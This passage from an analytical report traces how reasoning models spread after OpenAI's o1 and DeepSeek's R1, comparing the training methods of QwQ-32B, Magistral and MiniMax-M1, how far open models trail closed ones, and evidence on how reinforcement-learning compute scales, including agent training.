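Within six months of OpenAI's release of o1-preview, at least six other developers had released a reasoning model. Three of them, including DeepSeek, had done so before R1 came out. R1 can't have caused those early models, so the speed of the spread only partly reflects R1's influence.

| Release | Developer and model | Open weights | Method published | Training | Before R1? |
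|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI, o1-preview | No | No | RL, no details | Yes |
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek, R1-Lite | No | No | No details | Yes |
| 28 November 2024 | Alibaba, QwQ-32B-Preview | Yes | No | No details | Yes |
| December 2024 | Google, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | No | No details | Yes |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek, R1 | Yes | Yes | RL, and SFT on its own models' output | – |
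| January 2025 | Moonshot, Kimi k1.5 | No | Yes | RL | Under way |
| February 2025 | xAI, Grok 3 | No | No | No details | Unknown |
| 24 February 2025 | Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No | No | No details | Unknown |
| 5 March 2025 | Alibaba, QwQ-32B | Yes | In outline | SFT, then RL | Preview was |
| 16 April 2025 | OpenAI, o3 | No | No | RL, no details | Announced in December 2024 |
| April 2025 | Alibaba, Qwen3 | Yes | Yes | RL for the largest models, distillation for the small ones | Unknown |
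| June 2025 | Mistral, Magistral | Small version only | Yes | RL alone for the large model, both for the small one | Unknown |
| June 2025 | MiniMax, MiniMax-M1 | Yes | Yes | SFT, then RL | Unknown |
| November 2025 | Allen Institute for AI, Olmo 3 | Yes | Yes, with data and code | SFT, preference training and RL | No |

xAI and Anthropic published no training recipe for their models. Anthropic did let users set how many tokens Claude could spend on thinking.

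How long an open model took to match o1 depends on the version of o1 and the starting date. Alibaba released QwQ-32B-Preview 11 weeks after o1-preview, and it scored 50.0% on the 2024 AIME, above o1-preview's 44.6%. R1 matched the full o1 in mathematics 130 days after OpenAI announced o1, but only 34 days after OpenAI released the version that DeepSeek compared R1 with. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis based on a private benchmark called WeirdML, describes R1 as the first really capable open reasoning model but finds that it did not fully catch up. According to the same analysis, open models took more than a year to reproduce GPT-4's ability, so R1's four months was still fast.

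### QwQ-32B

Alibaba followed its preview with a finished model, QwQ-32B, six weeks after R1. In its announcement, quoted by Willison (2025) in *QwQ-32B*, Alibaba claimed performance comparable to R1's from a model with 32 billion weights, about a twentieth of R1's total. That ratio somewhat overstates QwQ-32B's efficiency, because R1 uses only 37 billion of its weights for any one token. The two models do a similar amount of calculation per token, though QwQ-32B needs far less memory. Alibaba Cloud says QwQ-32B runs on consumer hardware.

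Alibaba trained QwQ-32B with both supervised examples and reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek had trained R1, according to the model description on DeepInfra's *QwQ 32B* page. Alibaba's post, reproduced in AI News Hub's *QwQ-32B*, opens by citing R1's cold-start data and multi-stage training as an example of what reinforcement learning could do. Alibaba also worked on getting the model to use tools and adjust to their results, which R1's training had mostly left out.

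DeepSeek advised training small models by distillation, based on an experiment with a Qwen model the same size as QwQ-32B. If Alibaba's claim about QwQ-32B is right, a 32-billion-weight model could get close to R1 when trained with both supervised examples and reinforcement learning. But Alibaba disclosed too little about where the examples came from for readers to tell how much each method contributed.

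### Magistral

Mistral, a French company, gave a much fuller account of its first reasoning models. *Magistral* (2025) describes training the larger one, Magistral Medium, without reasoning examples from any other reasoning model. This makes it the closest thing to an independent R1-Zero at commercial scale, except that Mistral didn't start from a base model as DeepSeek did. It started from Mistral Medium 3, which had already been post-trained as an ordinary chatbot.

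| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Medium 3 | 26.8% | 21.2% | 59.6% | 29.1% |
| Magistral Medium | 73.6% | 64.9% | 70.8% | 59.4% |
| R1-Zero (January version) | 71.0% | – | 73.3% | 50.0% |
| R1 | 79.8% | 70.0% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

DeepSeek's revised paper gives R1 75% on the 2025 AIME. Mistral's 44-point gain on the same exam is hard to attribute to leaked questions or to a starting score lowered by badly formatted answers, the two problems that had undermined many small reproductions. Mistral's starting model could already answer questions, and its score was averaged over 64 runs.

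Mistral kept GRPO, the outcome reward and DeepSeek's idea of rewarding a consistent language. A response earned 0.1 for the right format, 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 more if the problem, reasoning and answer were all in the same language. In early runs without the language reward, the model mixed English, Chinese and Russian. Mistral translated a tenth of its problems into six other languages, and the model learned to reason in whatever language the user wrote in, but it scored 4.3 to 9.9 points lower on translated AIME problems than on the English ones.

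Most of Mistral's changes to GRPO came from DAPO, which had been published three months earlier. Mistral also tested Liu and colleagues' objection to dividing by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. Changing that division made no significant difference to accuracy or to the growth in response length.

Mistral's biggest change was to keep the GPUs that generate responses running all the time, instead of leaving some idle while the longest responses finished. It sent them new weights in under five seconds without interrupting the responses in progress, so a response could begin under one version of the model and end under a later one. In principle this makes the training signal less reliable, but Mistral found that training still worked as long as not too many responses were in progress for each update.

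Mistral filtered 699,000 mathematics problems down to 38,000. An existing model attempted each one 16 times, and Mistral dropped the problems that the model always failed or nearly always solved. Mistral then trained a 24-billion-weight model on what was left and used this stronger model to grade the whole original set again, because the first round had probably discarded many good problems as unsolvable. If most of the stronger model's attempts agreed on an answer that differed from the stored one, Mistral removed the problem because the stored answer might be wrong.

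Mistral also repeated DeepSeek's comparison of distillation with reinforcement learning, using a model with 24 billion weights and Magistral Medium as the teacher:

| Training of Mistral Small 3 | AIME 2024, pass@1 | AIME 2024, vote over 64 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 65.4% | 90.0% | 63.4% | 52.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 65.8% | 86.7% | 68.8% | 46.4% |
| Distillation, then reinforcement learning | 70.7% | 83.3% | 68.2% | 55.8% |

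In DeepSeek's version, distillation scored 25 points higher than reinforcement learning. Here the two methods tie on AIME, and each does better on some of the other tests. Magistral Medium scored about the same on AIME as Dev2, DeepSeek's main teacher, so a weak teacher doesn't explain the difference. The improvements to GRPO probably explain some of it, and the starting model, which had already been through post-training, may too. DeepSeek's result now seems more specific to one run than true of small models in general. Combining the two methods gave the best single answers, although the number of problems solved by majority vote fell from 27 to 25. That change is too small to rely on, but it is what one would expect if reinforcement learning made the model's responses more alike.

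In two smaller experiments, reasoning RL in one subject also improved performance in another. Training only on mathematics raised the 24-billion-weight model's programming score by 15.6 points, and training only on programming raised its AIME score by 17.5 points. Magistral Medium also got better at questions about images, though it had trained only on text. These gains were all on exam questions with definite answers, so they are limited evidence that reasoning RL is general.

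### MiniMax-M1

Apart from DeepSeek, the Chinese company MiniMax published the clearest figure for the cost of training a reasoning model. According to *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the reinforcement learning took three weeks on 512 H800s, the same hardware DeepSeek used for R1, and would have cost $534,700 to rent. That is about 258,000 GPU-hours, compared with 147,000 to train R1-Zero and R1 and create their data. M1 uses more weights per token than R1, 45.9 billion of its 456 billion, and it learned to write responses of up to 80,000 tokens.

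Like DeepSeek's $294,000, the figure leaves out the work that made the run possible. Before reinforcement learning, MiniMax trained its existing base model on another 7.5 trillion tokens, 70% of them from science, code, books and reasoning. By the usual rule of thumb, this took about 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations. If MiniMax's chips did as much work per hour as DeepSeek's did for V3, that would be roughly 1.7 million GPU-hours, or $3.3 million at $2 each. This training therefore probably cost about six times as much as the advertised run. The preparation also included SFT on long chains of thought, around 60% of them in mathematics and programming.

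MiniMax's main change to the model was in attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to earlier ones. The computation needed for ordinary attention grows with the square of the text's length. Seven of every eight layers in M1 instead use a form whose computation grows in proportion to length. At 100,000 tokens, M1 needs about a quarter of the operations that R1 would, so longer reasoning takes less computation in both training and use.

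With the new architecture, the software that generated responses and the software that updated the weights calculated slightly different probabilities for the same tokens, which was enough to stop the reward from rising. This problem did not appear in smaller, conventional models, and DeepSeek's paper gave no indication of it. MiniMax traced the error to the model's last layer and fixed it by using more precise numbers there. It also cut off any response in which 3,000 tokens in a row each had a probability above 0.99, a sign that the model was stuck in a loop.

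MiniMax replaced GRPO's clipping too. It made 16 updates from each batch of responses, and found that words such as "Wait", "However" and "Recheck" started out rare and jumped in probability after the first update. Clipping then removed them from the remaining updates, so the model was slow to learn the very habits that long reasoning needs. DAPO's higher limit helped less than MiniMax wanted. Its own algorithm, CISPO, maximises this quantity, averaged over every token in the group:

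min(ρ, 1 + ε) · A · log π

Here ρ is GRPO's probability ratio for each token, A is GRPO's advantage, and π is the token's current probability. CISPO treats the first factor as a constant. Suppose the limit is 1.28 and a token in a correct response has gone from 1% to 2%, so ρ is 2. GRPO would now ignore the token. CISPO keeps raising its probability, but with a weight of 1.28 instead of 2. In a test on Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO's data, CISPO reached DAPO's AIME score in half as many steps.

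MiniMax put more work into learned preference rewards than DeepSeek, which had used them only in a short final stretch of R1's training. MiniMax began with problems that rules could check, including several thousand software bugs whose fixes could be tested, then gradually mixed in 25,000 general tasks scored by reward models. These models gave longer responses higher scores whether or not they were better. Attempts to prevent this in advance mostly failed, so MiniMax had to watch for responses that grew longer without improving and recalibrate the reward models during the run.

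| Test | R1 | R1-0528 | MiniMax-M1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 79.8% | 91.4% | 86.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 70.0% | 87.5% | 76.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 49.2% | 57.6% | 56.0% |
| SimpleQA | 30.1% | 27.8% | 18.5% |

M1 beat the original R1 at mathematics and repairing software. But DeepSeek had updated R1 in May, and the updated version was well ahead of M1 in mathematics.

### How far open models trail closed ones

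None of these open models led the field for long, if at all. Epoch AI measures the delay with its Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. For each day, it takes the best open model and looks for the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. Other measurements use narrower tests:

| Measure | Period | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's general index | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
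| Epoch's general index | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI's cyber tests | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI's cyber tests | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch's cyber index | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The three-month figure is an average over nearly three years, so the rise to four months doesn't show that open models are falling behind. Both figures also favor open models, because Epoch counts an open model as level if it comes out ahead in as few as 5% of its statistical resamples. If Epoch required the open model's own score to be higher, the delay in 2026 would be six months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 on its release in April 2026, below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier.

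The true delay may be longer, since Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and that companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also cautions that private tests may overstate the gap, because the people who run them often reach open models through outside hosts, which may run the models badly.

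The cyber figures marked AISI in the table come from the UK's AI Security Institute. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse on the long attack than on the short tasks. AISI considers the long attacks weaker evidence because it has few of them and the simulated networks had no active defenders. It also warns against drawing conclusions about skills other than cyber, or assuming that open models will soon repeat the large jumps that two closed models made that April. A later joint test with the American government's AI centre supports that caution,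 since Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

A delay of a few months can still matter a lot commercially. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write that "no one actually used R1 to do any economically valuable work", which is surely an exaggeration. They contrast R1 with the open models of mid-2026, which they think can do many of the programming and agent tasks that customers pay Anthropic for.

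### DeepSeek after R1

DeepSeek never released a model called R2. Its list of releases, which runs to 13 November 2026, includes one update to R1, on 28 May 2025, and no later model in the R series. The update greatly improved R1's scores, but in MiniMax's tests it could generate twice as many tokens as the original.

DeepSeek made reasoning a setting instead of releasing a second reasoning model. V3.1, released in August 2025, can answer with or without a long chain of thought. The name "deepseek-reasoner", which customers used to access R1 when it came out, was listed by Epoch AI as the thinking mode of V3.2 by December 2025. V3.2 scored 146.5 on Epoch's index, compared with 142.2 for the updated R1 and 133.1 for the original V3.

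DeepSeek previewed V4 in April 2026 and released the finished Pro version in August. V4.1-Flash followed on 10 September. It has a different architecture and accepts images as well as text. DeepSeek then did more reinforcement learning on programming and released an update to V4.1-Flash on 17 October, which is the newest model on the list. The November entry is a set of tools, such as web search and speech recognition, for people building applications.

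### What spread the method

The first wave of reasoning models came from developers working in parallel. OpenAI's announcement showed that reinforcement learning on long chains of thought worked, and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Google and Moonshot were all building reasoning models before anyone outside DeepSeek could read the R1 paper. If DeepSeek had kept its method secret, Moonshot would still have made the main idea public within days by publishing its similar method, but there would have been no strong open model to show that it worked.

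The R1 paper mattered more to developers who came later. *Magistral* credits it with giving the field "crucial insights", and both Mistral and MiniMax built on GRPO. But they relied just as much on the groups that had tried to reproduce R1 and published corrections that were possible because DeepSeek had published its method. By June 2025, both companies were training with changes from DAPO.

R1's weights spread reasoning more directly through distillation. Even Mistral, which avoided distilling R1, benefited from other groups' efforts to do so. For Magistral Small, it took many of its questions from OpenThoughts and Open-R1, two collections assembled to distil R1, and had its own model write the answers.

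Researchers who change jobs can take methods with them. This route is the hardest to trace because no company publishes what it learned from a new employee. Such moves probably contributed little to R1, since DeepSeek hires many of its researchers straight from Chinese universities.

Publication did not make the method easy to use. Mistral and MiniMax released their models about five months after R1, slightly longer than DeepSeek had needed after o1 with no recipe to follow. They may have started late or waited for better base models. But much of what they report is engineering work on fast generation, numerical precision and clean problems, which each company had to do on its own hardware. Computing power also limits what developers can do. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. All three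 can afford a $534,700 training run, but not all of them can afford one a thousand times larger.

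## 2025 and 2026: what happened when more compute went into reasoning RL

The early-2025 argument was that gains from reasoning RL were easy to achieve for very little money, and that they would continue as developers spent hundreds or thousands of times more. The first claim can be true without the second, because a method that achieves a lot with its first million dollars may achieve little with the next billion.

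### Spending catches up with pre-training

By mid-2025 at least one developer claimed to use as much compute for reasoning RL as for pre-training. Developers disclose little about how much compute they use for each, and the figures below come partly from Epoch AI's estimates.

| Model | Computing for reinforcement learning | Share of pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | About 46,000 responses | Under 0.01% |
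| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (NVIDIA) | 140,000 GPU-hours | Under 1% |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 GPU-hours | 3.8% |
| o3 | About 10 times o1's | Not disclosed |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 10 times Grok 3's | About 100%, according to xAI |

The two smallest shares are a little misleading. Before reinforcement learning, Microsoft and NVIDIA had fine-tuned their models on reasoning generated by o3-mini and R1, so part of the result came from training that other companies had already paid for.

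The o3 figure comes from a chart OpenAI showed at the model's launch without explaining what the compute axis measured. Epoch AI interpreted it as the compute used for reasoning training alone. The earliest version of o1 on the chart used a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scored about 25% on AIME, which would be very unlikely if the axis included pre-training.

xAI's *Grok 4* (2025), the launch announcement of 9 July, says the company ran reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" on its cluster of 200,000 GPUs and expanded its checkable training problems from mostly mathematics and code to many more fields. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reports a tenfold increase over Grok 3 in computing for reinforcement learning. According to R&D World, an xAI co-founder claimed that the company used ten times as much as any rival model, though he could only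 have been guessing about the rivals.

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said at the Grok 4 launch that training had grown tenfold since Grok 3. That is probably true only of the reinforcement learning. If both models used 1 unit of compute for pre-training, and reinforcement learning grew from 0.1 units to 1, total training compute rose from 1.1 units to 2, or by about 80%. Another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning would raise the total from 2 units to 11, which is 5.5 times as much.

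Developers could at first scale up reasoning training cheaply, but they quickly used up the easy gains. R1's reasoning training could have grown roughly 19-fold before it cost as much as training the base model. For a company in xAI's position, the cheap increases had ended ten months after o1-preview came out.

In May 2025, Epoch AI forecast that reasoning training would catch up with the largest training runs within about a year. If xAI's claim is accurate, xAI reached that point in two months, and Todd's 2026 update suggests that others followed. Growth then very likely slowed, as Epoch AI expected, given developers' budgets, but this is harder to check because developers rarely publish how much compute they use.

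### Ord's case that reinforcement learning scales poorly

Developers might still accept the higher price if each tenfold increase improved their models enough. In November 2025 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, argued that it doesn't. He started from the two charts in OpenAI's announcement of o1, each of which covers about a hundredfold increase in computing:

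- A hundredfold increase in computing at test time raised o1's AIME score from roughly 20% to 80%.
- A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%.

The line for RL training is about half as steep as the line for test-time compute. Because the compute axes are logarithmic, Ord concludes that RL training needs twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain. Going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much training compute, compared with 100 times as much test-time compute. His rounding somewhat overstates the training increase, since a gain of 33 points per hundredfold increase implies about 4,000-fold. The o3 chart fits his figure better, with scores rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

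Ord finds the same ratio when he compares models. o3, which was trained with ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, matched o1's scores using about a third as many tokens. GPT-5 had a similar advantage over o3 on two other tests, which Ord says would fit another tenfold increase. But OpenAI hasn't said how much reinforcement learning GPT-5 received, so that comparison can't confirm the pattern.

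He also argues that much of the original gain came from longer responses. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored somewhat higher than its non-reasoning predecessor at the same response length, and gained much more by writing about 30 times as many tokens. Training a model to do this may add 1% to its training cost, but each answer of that length costs 30 times as much to generate.

The jumps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4 each took about 100 times more pre-training compute. Ord estimates that an equal improvement from reinforcement learning would take a million times more compute for that training. For Grok 4, that would mean replacing each of the 200,000 GPUs in xAI's data centre with five data centres of the same size.

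I don't put much weight on the millionfold figure. It comes from multiplying two rough exchange rates, and one of the two sources for the rate between pre-training and test-time compute is a study of board games. The factor of two between training and test time is better supported, but nearly all the evidence comes from one company's models, and much of it from one school mathematics exam.

Ord's argument is open to other objections. Reinforcement learning and long responses aren't really competing sources of progress, because by his own account the training lets a model make good use of the extra tokens. A curve from a single training run also can't include the effect of improving the method between runs. And Ord assumes that scaling up pre-training has stalled, which some readers disputed when he posted the argument online. If base models are still getting better, reinforcement learning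 doesn't have to produce the next big improvement alone.

None of these objections removes the budget constraint. Ord allows that RL compute may grow another 10- or 100-fold beyond GPT-5's level, but he thinks that will be "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

### Ceilings and efficiency

Ord had to work from published charts. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, ran the experiments themselves, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Most of the authors did the work at Meta. They trained a model with 8 billion weights on mathematics problems and regularly tested it on 1,000 problems held back from the same collection. They found that its pass rate followed an S-shaped curve:

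R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

- C is the computing spent so far, and R(C) is the pass rate at that point.
- R₀ is the pass rate at the start.
- A is the ceiling, the pass rate that the run would approach with unlimited computing.
- C_mid is the computing needed to get halfway from R₀ to A.
- B sets how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose a model starts at 21% and has a ceiling of 61%, the value Khatri and colleagues estimated for their best method. If C_mid is 4,000 GPU-hours and B is 2, the formula gives:

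| GPU-hours | Share of the possible gain | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20% | 29% |
| 4,000 | 50% | 41% |
| 8,000 | 80% | 53% |
| 16,000 | 94% | 59% |
| 32,000 | 98% | 60% |

Doubling from 4,000 to 8,000 hours adds 12 points, while doubling from 16,000 to 32,000 adds less than 2. A developer who saw only the first three rows might greatly overestimate the gain from the next doubling.

A better method can raise the ceiling, or it can reach the same ceiling with less computing. Short experiments easily confuse the two. Khatri and colleagues found that some methods that led at small budgets fell behind at larger ones. They tested many of the changes that other groups had made to GRPO:

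| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| MiniMax's more precise numbers in the last layer | Ceiling rose from 52% to 61% |
| MiniMax's CISPO in place of DAPO's clipping | Much higher ceiling |
| Keeping the generators running, as Mistral did | About the same ceiling, reached sooner |
| Removing the division by the standard deviation, as in Dr. GRPO | Little difference |
| Allowing responses of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | Higher ceiling, reached later |
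| Larger batches of problems | Higher ceiling, reached later |

The team combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL. Removing them one at a time hardly changed the ceiling and mostly affected efficiency. The gains in the table therefore overlap and can't be added together. The precision fix made little difference to ScaleRL on the 8-billion-weight model, but it still helped on a larger mixture-of-experts model.

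These results support Ord's view that adding compute to a fixed method gives diminishing returns. But they also complicate his argument, because other groups' corrections to GRPO as DeepSeek published it raised the maximum performance, and so did a better starting model. Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model, overtook the 8-billion-weight model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

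Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run and used it to predict the next 50,000. The actual results closely followed the prediction. For Scout, they fitted a curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and predicted results up to 45,000. From three repeats of a shorter run, they estimated a margin of error of about 2 points on the curve's ceiling.

These predictions can help a developer choose between methods, but they reach only two or three times beyond the data, while the optimists of early 2025 were talking about a thousandfold increase. The curve also holds only for a fixed model and set of training problems. Using more compute in these experiments meant repeating the same roughly 52,000 problems, so a lack of new problems may explain part of the ceiling.

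Researchers disagree about whether the S-shape is right. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), the flat part usually appears so late that most training runs never reach it, and several groups instead fit a straight line against the logarithm of compute. Both curves matched the data almost perfectly in the range used for fitting. The straight line must eventually fail because a pass rate can't exceed 100%, but a good fit early in a run can't show where the curve will flatten. Predictions were reliable up to about twice the compute used for fitting in mathematics, and less reliable in coding and planning, where training was noisier.

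### Training agents

Developers were meanwhile changing what they trained models to do. R1 learned mostly from problems that it could finish in one response. An agent has to act, see what happens and decide what to do next. Training one to repair software, for example, works like this:

1. A program starts a sandbox, an isolated computer that contains the faulty software.
2. The model writes some reasoning and a command. The sandbox runs the command and returns its output.
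3. The model reads the output and chooses another command, perhaps hundreds of times.
4. When the model stops, a program runs tests on the repaired software and gives a reward.
5. The training algorithm compares this rollout with others for the same task, as GRPO does in mathematics.

The core of R1's method still applies, because the reward can still depend only on the outcome. Most of the new work goes into steps 1 to 3, which require building the environments, writing tests that a model can't easily cheat, and running an enormous number of copies at once. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a platform that handles hundreds of thousands of sandboxes in a single cluster, ranging from simple function calls to complete virtual machines. xAI also used reinforcement learning to train Grok 4 to run code and choose its own web searches.

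Agent rollouts are slow. At 50 tokens a second, the speed at which DeepSeek served R1, a rollout of 200,000 tokens takes over an hour, not counting time spent waiting for commands to finish. In R1-Zero's training, each round of 8,192 responses took about 18 minutes. A developer therefore gets fewer rewards for the same amount of computing.

Hardware failures and higher-priority jobs also interrupt long rollouts. DeepSeek points out that repeatedly restarting the unfinished ones would fill the training data with short responses and teach the model to prefer them, because long responses are more likely to be interrupted. An interruption after 30 minutes, for example, would cut off a two-hour response but not a 10-minute one. DeepSeek therefore saves every token as the model writes it and resumes from the same point. It also records the result of each command, so that a resumed rollout doesn't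 delete a file or submit a form twice.

DeepSeek changed the model to suit long tasks that involve tools. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% as much compute per token as V3.2 did. It also keeps its earlier reasoning throughout a task that involves tools, whereas V3.2 discarded its reasoning whenever the user sent a new message and then had to reconstruct it. According to Hugging Face's post on *DeepSeek-V4*, these changes were meant to fix failures such as agents stopping early, running out of context or getting worse at using tools halfway through a long task.

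For V4, DeepSeek also replaced V3.2's mixed-task reinforcement learning stage with on-policy distillation from specialist models. This makes "RL compute" harder to define, because a developer could reasonably count only the specialists' training or also include the distillation that combines them.

Tasks without reliable checks remain harder to train on. For these, DeepSeek wrote rubrics and trained the model both to write responses and to judge them against the rubrics. It reports that this needed few human annotations and gave robust scores. In DeepSeek's own comparison on everyday Chinese writing tasks, V4-Pro beat Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 62.7% to 34.1%, though Claude Opus 4.5 was better on the most demanding prompts. A model that judges writing like its own may miss the flaws it tends to produce, and these tasks have no test suite or stored answer to reveal them. xAI said it still planned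 to tackle complex real-world problems after Grok 4.

### What the capability trends can show

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index shows no clear slowdown in 2026. A slowdown would be expected if reasoning RL had been the main source of progress and the period when it could be scaled up with little compute had ended in 2025. According to Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. Data up to September 2026 show a rise of about 14 points a year since September 2024, which is roughly the same rate.

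METR's time horizon is closer to a measure of what agents do. It is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR calculated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. The faster rate multiplies the horizon by about 17 each year, and the slower one by less than 4. Later estimates by other groups are closer to a doubling every four months. By May 2026 the best model had a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considers its tasks unreliable for measuring anything longer, so the horizon can't show whether progress slowed after that.

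Both trends fit the optimists' view better than the pessimists', but neither isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. The index sped up about five months before OpenAI announced o1. Although dates like this are imprecise, reasoning models can't explain an acceleration that began before they were available.

Base models, which have not yet had any post-training, also improved. V4-Flash's base model beat V3.2's on most of DeepSeek's tests with about a third as many active weights. Reinforcement learning may still have contributed to this gain, because developers can include output from models trained with reinforcement learning in the next model's training text. Epoch AI suspected this had happened with Grok 3, whose non-reasoning version did surprisingly well on the 2025 AIME.

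The amount of reasoning that a test allows matters as well, and it matters much more on some tests than others. DeepSeek's results for V4-Pro show this:

| Test | Without long reasoning | Maximum reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| HMMT, February 2026 (competition mathematics) | 31.7% | 95.2% |
| Apex (harder mathematics) | 0.4% | 38.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 72.9% | 90.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 73.6% | 80.6% |
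| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 59.1% | 67.9% |

DeepSeek used reinforcement learning for both settings, so the table doesn't measure how much that training helped. It does show that long reasoning helps enormously in mathematics but only modestly in work with tools, where even a model that reasons briefly can try something and look at the result. A big rise on AIME therefore doesn't reliably predict how much an agent will improve. METR's time horizon also depends on the software that runs the agent, which companies usually improve along with the model.

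Whether the gains were robust therefore depends on what changed besides the amount of compute. More compute on the same model, problems and algorithm gives shrinking returns, and Khatri and colleagues' curves are good evidence of that at moderate scale. Reinforcement learning combined with better base models, new environments and corrected algorithms has coincided with fast progress for two years after o1, though nobody outside the companies can say how much of that progress it caused. Todd's hope that a thousand times more reinforcement learning would produce a capable AI researcher hasn't had a fair public test, because no developer has published results from two otherwise identical models that differ a thousandfold in the amount they received.
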